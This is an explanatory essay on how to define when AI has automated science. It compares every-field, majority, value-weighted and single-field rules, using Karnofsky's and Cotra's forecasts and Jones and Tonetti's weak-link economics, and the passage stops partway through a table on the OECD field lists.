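# Defining the automation of science: every field, most fields, the most valuable research, or AI research alone

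## What a science-automation milestone has to specify

A science-automation milestone is a stated condition under which artificial intelligence (AI) counts as having automated scientific research. Forecasters attach dates and probabilities to such conditions, economists build them into models of growth, and the heads of AI companies name years by which they expect to meet their own. Some conditions cover all of science and technology, while others cover a single branch, most often AI research. Two people who agree about everything AI will be able to do in 2030 can still disagree about whether it will have automated science by then, because they define automating science differently.

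Much of the current discussion goes back to 2021, when Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* introduced the term PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that can do essentially all of the human work needed to speed up progress in science and technology. PASTA could be one system or a collection of systems, and Karnofsky thought a collection more likely. He pictured some AIs trained to write papers, others to critique designs or plan manufacturing, and "manager" AIs to divide up the work. Each type would have its own customers and revenue, and at some point a set of them could do everything in research that used to need a person.

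### Why forecasters chose science

Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and his interest in research came out of a larger question about where to put money. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He noted that new technologies and ideas seem to have driven both. AI that produced such technologies and ideas could therefore have an effect of the same size even if it lacked many other human abilities.

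Another argument rests on feedback. Over the long run of history, more ideas supported more people, who in turn had more ideas. Today, in Karnofsky's account, the supply of human minds sets the limit, since population grows only so fast and computers can help with research but cannot do all of it. PASTA would remove that limit because its systems could copy themselves, run at different speeds and look for cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson put at least a 10% probability on AI raising the world economy's growth from about 3% a year, its rate since 1900, to 30% this century, which would double the economy every two or three years. He presented this as plausible, not proven. His scenario depended on AI doing more than research, including starting new businesses and running factories.

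Another motive was to avoid the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which usually means AI that matches people at every kind of task. Karnofsky thought that the term carried unnecessary baggage and that something narrower would be enough to transform the world. The term has since become more problematic. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster formerly at Open Philanthropy and now at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gave an example to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. On a panel in New York, the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and seven or eight panellists raised their hands to say that it would more likely than not arrive by 2030. Cotra, who did not raise hers, took this as a sign that people had watered the idea down.

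In January 2026, Cotra examined definitions of AGI in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while Wikipedia's definition refers to "virtually all cognitive tasks". The commentator Dean Ball had just argued that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent Anthropic model, was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed because she thought the model could not do some useful things people do, such as running a profitable vending machine. She concluded that people interpret phrases like "virtually all" very differently.

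PASTA narrows the subject to research, and so avoids arguments about vending machines. But "essentially all" is no more exact than "virtually all".

### Fields, a bar and a rule

A milestone that a judge could one day declare reached or not has to specify the units to count, the test each unit must pass, and how to combine the results.

The units are fields of research, such as organic chemistry or AI research. Where their boundaries fall can matter as much as how many there are. Cotra, for instance, separates AI research from AI production, by which she means the whole chain of chips, chip factories, factory equipment and power plants that AI systems run on. Production requires robots and a wide range of physical skills, so a forecaster who included it in "AI research" would be forecasting a far more demanding milestone under the same name.

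The test for a single field is the per-field bar, and most of the difficulty lies there. Then comes the aggregation rule, which turns results for many fields into one verdict on science as a whole. Four such rules are in play:

- Under the every-field rule, AI has automated science only when the last field passes the bar.
- Under the majority rule, it has done so when more than half of the fields pass.
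- Under the value-weighted rule, it has done so when the fields that pass account for a set share of the economic value of research.
- Under the single-field rule, it has done so when one named field passes, and that field is usually AI research.

An invented example shows how much the definitions can differ. Suppose that science consists of five fields, with these shares of the total value of research: drug development 55%, AI research 15%, geology 15%, organic chemistry 10% and mathematics 5%. Suppose also that the value-weighted rule requires half of the total value.

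| Rule | AI passes in AI research, organic chemistry and mathematics | AI passes in drug development only |
|---|---|---|
| Every field | Not reached | Not reached |
| Majority | Reached (3 of 5) | Not reached (1 of 5) |
| Value-weighted | Not reached (30%) | Reached (55%) |
| Single field (AI research) | Reached | Not reached |

If every field passes, the other three rules are also met. The majority, value-weighted and single-field rules can be met in any order, depending on which fields are automated early and how valuable they are.

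Published definitions often mix the rules without comment. In Karnofsky's 2016 definition, one way for AI to count as transformative was to be able to do work that made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs "and/or" over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. The jobs test is a majority rule, while the wages test weights work by value. An AI that could do most low-paid work and little else might well meet only the jobs test. In the same essay, he allowed for an AI that makes major contributions to science "in one field or many", which leaves the aggregation rule open.

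Forecasters also change their milestones over time. In her 2020 forecast, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially research tasks. In *Two Year Update on My Personal AI Timelines*, Cotra (2022) lowered the requirement to automating most tasks in machine-learning research and engineering. The most obvious reason she gave for expecting this sooner was that one field should be easier to automate than all of them.

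### The bar for one field: take the humans away

In a later 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra approaches the question of what it would mean for a single field to pass by imagining that no human can work in a given sector of the economy and asking how far its output would fall. In every major sector the fall would be 100%, and this has always been true. Modern farms have ploughs, seed drills and combine harvesters, but without people the machines would sit idle and everyone would starve, just as they would have in the year 1000.

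She marks three points on the way from that state to full independence. Adequacy comes when removing the humans would no longer reduce output to zero, so machines alone could make some progress in the field, however slowly and badly. Parity comes when losing the AI would slow the field more than losing all the humans. People may still be better at many important subtasks then, and forcing AIs to take those over would hurt progress, but human labour as a whole has become the less important input. Supremacy comes when removing the humans would raise output. Chess has already reached this point. A person paired with a chess program can draw against another program by deferring to the machine on every move, but the person contributes nothing, and someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would leave people out.

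Cotra had already set a bar of this kind for AI research. In her January forecasts for 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence, she defined AI research and development as (nearly) fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress on the relevant benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, would slow by less than 25%. She called the figure "pretty arbitrary" and pointed out that a higher threshold would make the milestone easier to reach and a lower one would make it harder. At that point, she wrote, human researchers would set broad goals, each worth several person-years of work, and teams of thousands of AI agents would run dozens of experiments to pursue them. Her definition therefore allows human researchers to still be of some use, as long as losing them would slow progress by less than a quarter.

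The definition is more exact than most but still leaves some things open. The 25% loss is relative to the pace of humans and AIs together. If AI had already made the company four times as fast as its staff would be alone, a 25% loss would leave it three times as fast. The definition also removes only the technical staff, so anyone else whose work keeps the company running stays.

A milestone also has to specify how long the AIs are given, especially at the low end of the scale. Cotra thought in 2026 that AI research had probably not reached adequacy, because progress would stop within weeks if agents replaced all the researchers. But she was not certain, since tens of thousands of agents writing "horrendous slop code" might push the frontier forward a little over several years. A judge who gave them a month could therefore reach the opposite verdict from one who gave them five years. Nobody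 is likely to run the experiment, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could only just do it, so the evidence, at least for adequacy, will have to be indirect.

A milestone must also specify whether AI has to do the work or only be able to do it. Cotra required actual use for a related milestone, an AI population that could sustain itself if every human died, because AI might be capable of maintaining power plants while people still did the job. If those people then died, the AIs might struggle to build the robots they needed in time. She accepted this requirement because she expected AI companies and their suppliers, which are lightly regulated and open to new technology, to automate themselves within a couple of years of being able to. That reasoning is much weaker for drug development, where trials need patients and approval from regulators, so AI could become able to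 do the work many years before it is actually used.

### Why the two losses need not sum to 100%

These measures of human and machine contributions can add up to more than 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. On a farm, removing the people would cut yields by 100%, and Cotra guesses that removing the tractors, weeders and tillers would cut them by well over 90%. So if humans contribute 70% of a field's output by such a measure, it doesn't follow that machines contribute the other 30%.

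Economists call such inputs complements, and the standard illustration is a pair of shoes. In the Macmillan economics textbook's *Figure 4.10 Indifference Curves for Perfect Complements*, a person with two left shoes and two right shoes gains nothing from a third right shoe. Losing all the left shoes reduces the number of usable pairs by 100%, and so does losing all the right shoes. Perfect substitutes are the opposite extreme. INOMICS's *Economics Terms A-Z* gives the example of electricity from two suppliers, since either does the same job. If each supplies half of a factory's power and neither has any to spare, losing either one cuts the power by half, so the two losses sum to 100%, compared with 200% for the shoes.

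The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At the extremes, it is zero for shoes and infinite for the two electricity suppliers. When σ is below 1, a scarce input limits output however plentiful the others become, and when it is above 1, enough of the plentiful input can make up for the shortage.

The losses can also add up to less than 100% if the two workforces largely duplicate each other. If a laboratory's AIs alone would reach 80% of the joint pace and its humans alone would reach 85%, firing the humans would slow the laboratory by 20%, so it passes Cotra's 25% test. Switching off the AIs would slow it by only 15%, so it has not reached parity by her other definition. Cotra describes the 25% definition as somewhat better than parity, which is true only if losing the AIs would by then slow the work more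 than losing the staff. That assumption is reasonable for a company whose AIs do most of the work, but it does not follow from the definition.

### Automating a field and speeding it up

The output a field would lose without its machines shows how much they have sped it up, while the output it would lose without its humans shows how far it is from automation. Reports of AI progress can easily confuse the two. Farming would lose over 90% of its yields without machinery, which means machinery has made it more than ten times as productive. By Cotra's measure, however, that machinery has automated nothing, because a farm without people still produces nothing. She places AI research in the same position in 2026, with AI agents clearly adding to productivity at AI companies but probably falling short of adequacy.

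Conversely, machines might reach adequacy by managing a small, slow version of a field on their own, while adding almost nothing to what its human researchers achieve.

PASTA combines the two, since it covers all the human activities that research needs and is meant to make research faster. It allows people to remain useful. In the 2016 essay, Karnofsky described AI that could perform every necessary function of human scientists unaided, but he noted that scientists might remain an important complement and that scientists and AI together might go faster than the AI alone. In Cotra's terms, he wanted something well beyond adequacy but did not insist on supremacy.

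### From one field to the whole of science

Once AI does the research in a field, what happens next depends on the returns to research effort, which are the number of times a technology's productivity doubles when the cumulative research put into it doubles. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* gives the example of doubling the cumulative research on AI software, where the returns are 1 if the software becomes twice as efficient and 2 if it becomes four times as efficient. When AI improves AI software, progress accelerates if the returns are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Cotra's names for these outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle".

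The choice of fields also matters because progress in one field can speed up research in others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

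How much automating one field of science helps the rest depends partly on whether fields are substitutes or complements. If they substitute for one another easily, fast progress in some makes up for slow progress elsewhere, and automating a few may be nearly as good as automating all. If they are complements, the slow fields hold back the fast ones. The same problem arises among tasks within a field. An AI that designs a thousand drug candidates a day does little to speed up the arrival of new drugs if clinical trials still take years. In *Weak Point in “Most Important Century”*, a follow-up of October 2021, Karnofsky wrote that the weakest point of his case was the possibility that AI might automate 99% of what science needs and progress would get stuck on the last 1%.

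## Requiring every field to be automated

Under the every-field rule, science reaches the milestone only when the last field meets the standard, no matter how much earlier the other fields met it or how much more they matter. People usually adopt the rule because of Karnofsky's worry about the last 1%.

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Progress in science and technology needs many inputs, and they are complements.
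2. When AI supplies most of the inputs in abundance, whichever one it cannot supply becomes the constraint.
3. Partial automation therefore brings modest gains, and the large gains have to wait for the remainder.
4. A science-automation milestone ought to mark the point at which the large gains arrive, so it ought to require every field.

Economists have worked through most of this argument for the tasks that make up a country's output, and to some extent for the tasks inside a research project. There is much less research on whether whole fields of science depend on one another in the same way, which the argument's last step assumes.

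### Karnofsky's last 1%

Karnofsky suggested that the 1% of the work AI could not do quickly might plausibly hold back the other 99%. For example, AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run experiments but fail to get clearance from regulators. Even systems that could do everything a scientist does might have to wait a long time for physical experiments to finish.

He thought the objection was about right as stated, and that people could keep a few tasks only if they were few enough not to slow things down. He also conceded that he had not shown how each activity that science needs, including waiting for results, could become fast or automatic.

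He replied that extreme automation need not cover the whole economy. He suggested it might be enough for AI systems to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, robots for mining and manufacturing, and space probes that could build more computers in space, where energy and metal are abundant. Robots would build the panels and the computers, the panels would power them, and the computers would run more AI. Energy, materials and computing power could then grow explosively while most of medicine, for example, still advanced at a human pace.

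The reply makes the list of fields much shorter, so someone who accepts Karnofsky's position has no reason to wait for the rest of science. But every field on the list must still be fully automated. If people had to run one stage of chip production by hand, that stage would limit the speed of the whole loop. It is unclear how short the list can be, and Karnofsky offered no detailed account of the activities involved. His confidence rested partly on conversations with informed people, which he admitted was less satisfying than such an account would be.

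### Weak links in the economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, is the fullest recent treatment of the problem. It builds on a 2019 paper that Charles Jones wrote with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. In that earlier model, machines take over a growing share of tasks at an assumed pace. Bottlenecks may limit growth, but explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Even a milestone that required automating every field of science would cover only the production of ideas.

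Jones and Tonetti start from the tasks that go into a country's output. Each task has an importance, αᵢ, and people or machines complete some amount of it, Yᵢ. Total output Y then follows from

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = the sum over all tasks of αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They assume that σ is below 1, which makes the exponent negative. A task that someone completes in huge quantities then adds almost nothing to the sum, while a scarce task adds a lot, and a large sum means low output. Infinite amounts of every task except one would leave only the scarce task's term, and output could not exceed what that task allowed. Economists call such a task a weak link.

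In the model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within any one task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. It automates the task once machines have improved enough relative to people to match their cost. Because the two cost the same at that moment, switching brings no gain by itself. The gain comes afterwards, as machines continue to improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machine productivity at the task level has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity in every sector they examined.

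As machines get better, the work they already do gets cheaper and takes up a smaller share of total spending, so further improvement there matters less. But as machines take over more tasks, their share of spending rises again. In the United States, these two effects have roughly offset each other. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. Over the same period, the share of income going to owners of capital rose only from 35% to 42%.

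They tested how much the second force mattered by asking what would have happened if no more tasks had passed to machines after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the historical rate. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output growth beyond what extra workers and equipment explain) would not have happened. This is good evidence for the middle of the argument, since large improvements on a fixed set of tasks do seem to run into diminishing returns. But this evidence depends on an estimate of how fast tasks moved from people to machines, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and rate their automation by decade. They call this measurement "heroic". If tasks actually moved half as fast as estimated, the lower bound on the machines' yearly advantage in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

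### What infinite productivity would buy

Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at one group of tasks and nothing else changes. Let s be the part of total cost that went on those tasks beforehand. In a competitive market, that is also their part of the sum in the equation above. When their quantity becomes infinite their term falls to zero, so the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its former size:

(new output ÷ old output)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1 − s

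Solving for the gain gives

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Part of cost on which AI becomes infinitely productive (s) | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |

The case of σ = 0.5 is like someone working through a series of steps one after the other. If a machine instantly does the steps that used to take 90% of her time, she finishes ten times as much. With σ = 0.3, the steps depend on each other more tightly, and she finishes less than three times as much.

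These gains are small compared with the gain from full automation, which is infinite in this formula. But a sevenfold rise in output is about what a century of growth at 2% a year produces. So even at σ = 0.3, Karnofsky's 99% case brings a large one-off gain, after which growth depends on the remaining 1%.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to much smaller parts of the economy. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if σ were 0.5 and by less than 1% if it were 0.3. They also consider all the cognitive work that someone could do remotely with a computer, which they take to be a third of output. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by 18% at σ = 0.3 and by 50% at σ = 0.5, and would more than triple it at σ = 0.75.

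These gains are in goods and services. They leave out any better ideas that the software or the cognitive work might produce, and those ideas are the main reason to want a milestone for science.

### Weak links inside research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to research. In his model, a research team divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress it can toward a goal, which can be as narrow as a better drug for one cancer or as broad as greater human longevity. How much AI helps depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are.

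His tasks are concrete and vary a lot by field. An economist using US administrative data has to get approval from the Census Bureau, work through a nearby research data centre and complete a disclosure process before publishing. Someone designing a cancer drug has to identify the mutation, work out the structure of the relevant protein, find a compound that disrupts it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. AI might soon write the economist's statistical code, but she would still need the Census Bureau's approval.

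He finds that, for small improvements, the percentage by which progress speeds up equals the percentage improvement in the machines multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on them. If a laboratory spends a fifth of its money on machines, making them 10% more productive speeds up its progress by about 2%.

Bottlenecks limit the gains from large improvements in AI. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks in a project, σ is 0.5, and AI and people start out costing the same for the same work. If AI becomes 100 times as productive, his formula gives progress about 3.3 times as fast. Making AI infinitely productive only raises that to 4 times. Further improvement adds little because machines already take only about 9% of the budget, down from 50%, when AI is 100 times as productive.

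A fourfold gain is still twice the table's figure for a 50% share at σ = 0.5, because the laboratory in this model can move its money. Once machines cost almost nothing, it can spend the whole budget on people for the tasks that AI cannot do. The exponent in the gain formula then becomes 1/(1−σ) instead of σ/(1−σ), which makes a large difference when AI covers nearly everything. At σ = 0.3, infinite productivity on tasks that make up 99% of the cost gives a gain of about 720 times instead of 7.2. Jones and Tonetti's 18% from cognitive work is likewise for an economy in which nobody changes jobs. If all the displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks and be just as valuable there, it would be about 78%.

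So the case for the every-field rule depends on σ and on how easily people can move to the work that AI leaves undone. A single laboratory can hire whoever it needs at the going wage, but science as a whole would have to retrain people, and a mathematician whose field AI had taken over could not start running clinical trials a month later. Some limiting inputs, such as the patients and time a trial needs, are not labour, so more staff can help only up to a point. The true gain probably lies between the results of the two formulas, nearer the lower one in the first years.

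### Looking ahead with the model

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model of the economy. Spending on research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research, a feedback loop they call a flywheel. A single process automates the production of both goods and ideas, so the simulations cannot show what would happen if AI automated science and left the rest of the economy to people.

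They run the model at two speeds. In one, machines throughout the economy improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically in private business. Growth then rises from 2% a year to just 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on a steady trend. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they did in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy could have infinite income; the result means that growth in the model keeps speeding up without limit.

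Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last few tasks. Machines may eventually be able to do everything, people may keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share may shrink towards zero without reaching it. If people keep 3%, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year.

This seems to support the every-field rule, since whether growth explodes can depend on the last few tasks. But a milestone set at the final task would come after most of the change that people living through it would notice. If past patterns continue, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If machines improve as fast as computers did, incomes reach 1.4, then 2.4, then 7.4 times their trend level before any explosion.

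The exact figures deserve little weight because they have changed between versions. The January draft of the same paper put output 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060, and warned that the numbers were likely to change. By March the 2060 figure was 13%. In slides for a May talk by Charles Jones (2026), titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth in the fast case reached 13.0% at a point where the March draft had 9.6%. The fast case also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the historical rate, so its dates are probably too early for an economy that has not yet sped up. In every version, weak links make the acceleration slow.

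### Two hard cases

Suppose AI meets the standard in every field except the classification of cave beetles, which still needs a few dozen specialists because no robot can crawl through the caves. Under the every-field rule, AI has not automated science, even if it has cured most cancers and redesigned the power grid. The first step of the argument, that inputs to progress are complements, is false here because no other field depends on the beetle results.

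Even treating the field as essential would not help much. Suppose that cave beetles account for 0.01% of the cost of research, and that the formula for goods applies to science. The specialists would then limit output, but infinite productivity in everything else would still multiply it by about 52 at σ = 0.3 and by 10,000 at σ = 0.5.

A related worry is that nobody will bother to automate some work. In a model by Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, the economy can keep growing without much of the work people do now, and machines may never take that work over. As Fortune (2026) explained it, this is because most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to replace, not because AI couldn't do it. If the same holds for research, and the bar for each field requires actual use of AI, the every-field milestone might never arrive. This problem goes away if the bar only requires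 that AI be able to do the work.

Now suppose that the only field not automated is research on scientific instruments. Benjamin Jones's account of cancer drug design includes cryo-electron microscopy, which produces images of proteins at very low temperatures, and mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. Existing machines would keep working, so cancer research would not stop. But any question that needed a sharper image would have to wait for human instrument designers, and the same would be true in structural biology, chemistry and much of physics. In this case it seems right not to call science automated, for the reasons the weak-link argument gives.

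The every-field rule treats the study of beetles the same as work on microscopes, which other fields rely on. One could repair it by counting only such fields, which is close to what Karnofsky did with his list of computers, panels, robots and probes. But somebody would then have to decide which fields matter. Avoiding that decision is one of the original rule's attractions, since it needs no threshold or weights. A single field that clearly fails the bar is enough to show that the milestone has not arrived.

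The boundaries between fields also matter under this rule, unless AI must pass in every part of a field to pass in the whole. If AI passes in chemistry only when it passes in both organic and inorganic chemistry, it makes no difference whether the judge lists one field or two. But Cotra's test for AI research tolerates a slowdown of up to 25% when the humans leave. Under a test like that, AI could pass in zoology without being able to study cave beetles, because losing a few dozen specialists would barely slow zoology down. A forecaster could therefore bring the milestone forward, perhaps by decades, just by listing fields more coarsely.

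New fields pose a similar difficulty, because the milestone may keep moving further away if every new discipline joins the list. Jones and Tonetti faced the same issue with tasks, and they fixed the list of tasks while letting the methods change. Tilling the soil, for example, has remained the same task as farmers went from working by hand to using an ox and a plough, and then a satellite-guided tractor. Defining fields by their questions, such as how cancers start, instead of by their methods would similarly fix the list of fields, though some questions are new too.

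Charles Jones writes in the working paper behind his talk that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If the definition counts that decision as part of research, AI might fall short in every field for as long as people want to keep making it. Jones also concludes that faster growth requires AI to automate "the vast majority" of the weak links. That condition is less strict than automating all of them, and it fits the simulations better than the every-field rule does.

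### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Most of the disagreement is about σ and how well the past predicts it. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3, relying on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers across the economy. One review of that literature argues for an average of 0.3, and more recent papers give figures between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures should be upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can respond to a change in wages by automating more tasks as well as by using different amounts of each task.

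Their other evidence concerns computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, one would expect the share of income paid for computers to have grown enormously. In US private business, that share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. This is consistent with σ below 1, although a single example is little help in estimating how far below.

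The exact value of σ matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti offer a rough test for whether feedback between automation and ideas is strong enough for explosive growth. The test multiplies the yearly rate at which human tasks pass to machines by 1/(1−σ), adds people's own productivity growth (0.5% a year), and divides the total by the economy's initial growth rate, for which they use 3%. If the result is above 1, growth explodes. The historical automation rate for private business is 1.7% a year, which gives a result of about 1 when σ is 0.3. With the other numbers unchanged, a σ of 0.5 gives 1.3. So a σ well inside the range of published estimates turns steady growth into explosive growth, although the explosion could still be a long way off.

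These estimates measure substitution between workers and machines in firms that make goods and services, but the every-field rule needs the elasticity of substitution between fields of research. That elasticity is probably very low for some pairs of fields, such as instrument design and structural biology, while other pairs hardly interact. A single number for all of science would hide these differences.

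The elasticity may also change as AI spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026) presents a model of computer vision in which firms pay a fixed cost to train a system. Calibrated to 2023 US data, the model projects that by 2035 vision systems will reach 23% of firms, which account for 60% of employment, and that the elasticity between labour and AI will fall from above 1 to below 1. If research followed the same course, AI would replace people easily at first, but bottlenecks would slow progress later, and forecasts extrapolated from the early period would be too optimistic. However, the model's elasticity is between workers and AI, not between tasks or fields, so it doesn't directly contradict the figure of 0.3.

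#### Can the work be rearranged?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay responding to the January draft, lists several ways the model may understate AI's effects. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. A pharmaceutical company whose AI designs a thousand drug candidates a day, for example, would spend its next dollar on speeding up trials.

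The historical rate of automation partly answers this objection, because firms had the same incentive in the past and the rate already reflects their efforts. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first, which accounts for some targeting of bottlenecks. The objection holds only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to target than they used to be. That is plausible for software but much less so for biological limits such as the time a tumour takes to respond to a drug.

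The essay also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a separate kind of labour that can grow much faster than the human population. This would help only with tasks that digital workers can do, and in Jones and Tonetti's terms a task that digital workers do well is one that AI has automated. The proposal therefore makes the model run faster without removing the weak links.

The suggestion that people and machines may do a task jointly is a bigger problem for the model. Jones and Tonetti treat them as alternatives, so better machines never make a person better at the task she still performs. They set human improvement at 0.5% a year, chosen "via introspection" to fit the low values in their data. If AI made a field biologist twice as fast at her remaining work, the weak link would get stronger without being automated. That would weaken the case for the every-field rule, because a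 field could stop holding back the others long before it counted as automated.

Firms can also change how they divide up the work. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a job as a sequence of steps, in which AI can run several neighbouring steps as a chain without handing the work back to a person. A firm may give AI a step in the middle of a chain even if a person would do it better, because this saves the cost of the handover. Small improvements in AI can then lead to sudden jumps in productivity. Researchers might likewise drop a slow step by redesigning the study, for example by replacing some animal tests with simulations. This works only if AI can do the step at all or if the step was never strictly necessary, and regulators who require human trials have decided that those trials are necessary.

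#### Will AI automate faster than machines did?

Another objection does not dispute the value of σ. The elasticity matters only while people still do some of the essential tasks. Once machines do all of them, human labour no longer limits output, and growth depends on the machines and on physical limits such as energy. Someone who expects general-purpose robots around 2030 can therefore accept a σ of 0.3 and still expect far faster growth than Jones and Tonetti do. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, so they include very little of the recent progress in AI. The essay makes a similar point about the assumptions on research. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, as it may, the historical relationship between research spending and new ideas would no longer hold.

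Jones and Tonetti's fast case is a partial answer, since it supposes that every industry improves like computers. It still takes about 40 years to reach the explosion. However, it keeps the historical pattern in which the last tasks are much harder to automate than the earlier ones, and general-purpose systems might not follow that pattern. Charles Jones defends the pattern with the example of self-driving cars. More than twenty years after the 2005 race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, most drivers are still human. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night, and running a kindergarten classroom.

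Most of those tasks have little to do with research, so people could keep doing them without affecting a milestone for science. The equivalent tasks within science are laboratory bench work, fieldwork, building instruments and running trials on people. These require capable robots, cooperative patients and regulatory approval, so a forecaster who uses the every-field rule is mostly predicting when those will be available.

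## Requiring a majority of fields

Under the majority rule, AI has automated science once more than half of all fields have met the standard for automation. Fields still waiting for robots, patients or regulators no longer prevent science from counting as automated, provided they are in the minority.

The majority rule is one case of a more general rule, in which a judge lists n fields, chooses a number k, and declares science automated when at least k of the fields have passed. The every-field rule sets k equal to n. The majority rule sets k to the first whole number above n/2, so a list of 20 fields needs 11 passes. A forecaster could also require two-thirds of the fields, or 90%. If k = 1, science counts as automated as soon as any field passes. This requirement is weaker than the single-field rule, which names the field beforehand.

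A rule that requires k fields to pass sets the milestone at the date the kth field passes. For the majority rule, this is roughly the median date, which doesn't depend on how late the last fields pass. If the last of 20 fields passes in 2200 instead of 2050, the every-field milestone comes 150 years later, but the majority milestone doesn't change.

OpenAI's definition of AGI, which Cotra quotes, differs from a majority-of-fields definition because it refers to "most economically valuable work", and research is only a small part of the work people do. AI could meet OpenAI's definition when no field of research had met its bar for automation, or it could automate most fields of research while people still did most paid work. So a forecast of AGI in OpenAI's sense is not a forecast that AI will automate most fields of science, even if the two happen close together.

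### What a majority has going for it

The cave beetles of the previous section cause no trouble here, because one stubborn field cannot hold up the verdict.

The majority rule is also less sensitive to mistakes. Suppose that AI has passed in all 42 fields on a list, and that a judge has a 2% chance of wrongly failing it in each. Under the every-field rule, the judge would miss the milestone 57% of the time. Under the majority rule, missing it would take 21 separate mistakes, which would practically never happen. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, but a judge who misunderstood laboratory work might wrongly fail AI in many fields at once. The protection also disappears when the true count is close to half, because one error can then change the result.

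A better reason to require a majority of fields is that the rule measures breadth. AI can succeed in a single field because of something peculiar to that field. For example, chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line. The same peculiarity probably could not explain success in more than half of science, where some fields depend on fossils, some on surveys and some on particle accelerators. The count therefore matters to anyone who wants to know whether AI has learned to do research in general or only one unusually convenient kind.

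The number of fields that have passed is probably more useful than whether a majority has. Nothing in particular happens when the 22nd field out of 42 passes. Elections use majorities because voters have equal standing and somebody has to win, and neither is true of fields of research. A forecaster could instead report each year how many fields have passed, without setting a threshold.

The rule also doesn't consider which fields are missing. Science could count as automated even if research on scientific instruments, which many other fields rely on, were not. A majority would be a sensible threshold if fields could easily substitute for one another, but it comes too early where they are complements.

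### The list decides the verdict

The most serious objection is that "more than half" depends on how someone divides science into fields. One official division to test this on is the list of fields kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that sets international standards for research statistics. Countries use the list when they report their research spending. The current version has 6 broad fields and 42 sub-fields, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Fields of Research and Development classification (FORD)*. The 2002 version had the same 6 broad fields but only 20 detailed classes, which the OECD's *Revised Field of Science and Technology (FOS) Classification in the Frascati Manual* (2007) lists beside the new ones. The revision split one of those 20, "mathematics and computer sciences", into two.

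Suppose AI meets the standard in mathematics and computer sciences, the physical sciences, electrical engineering, and all the social sciences and humanities, but not in chemistry, earth sciences, biology, the rest of engineering, medicine or agriculture. On the 2002 list, that is 10 fields out of 20, which is exactly half and not a majority. If the judge splits mathematics from computer sciences, as the OECD did, and changes nothing else, the count becomes 11 out of 21, and AI counts as having automated science even though its abilities haven't changed.

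| List used | Fields | Fields AI passes | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
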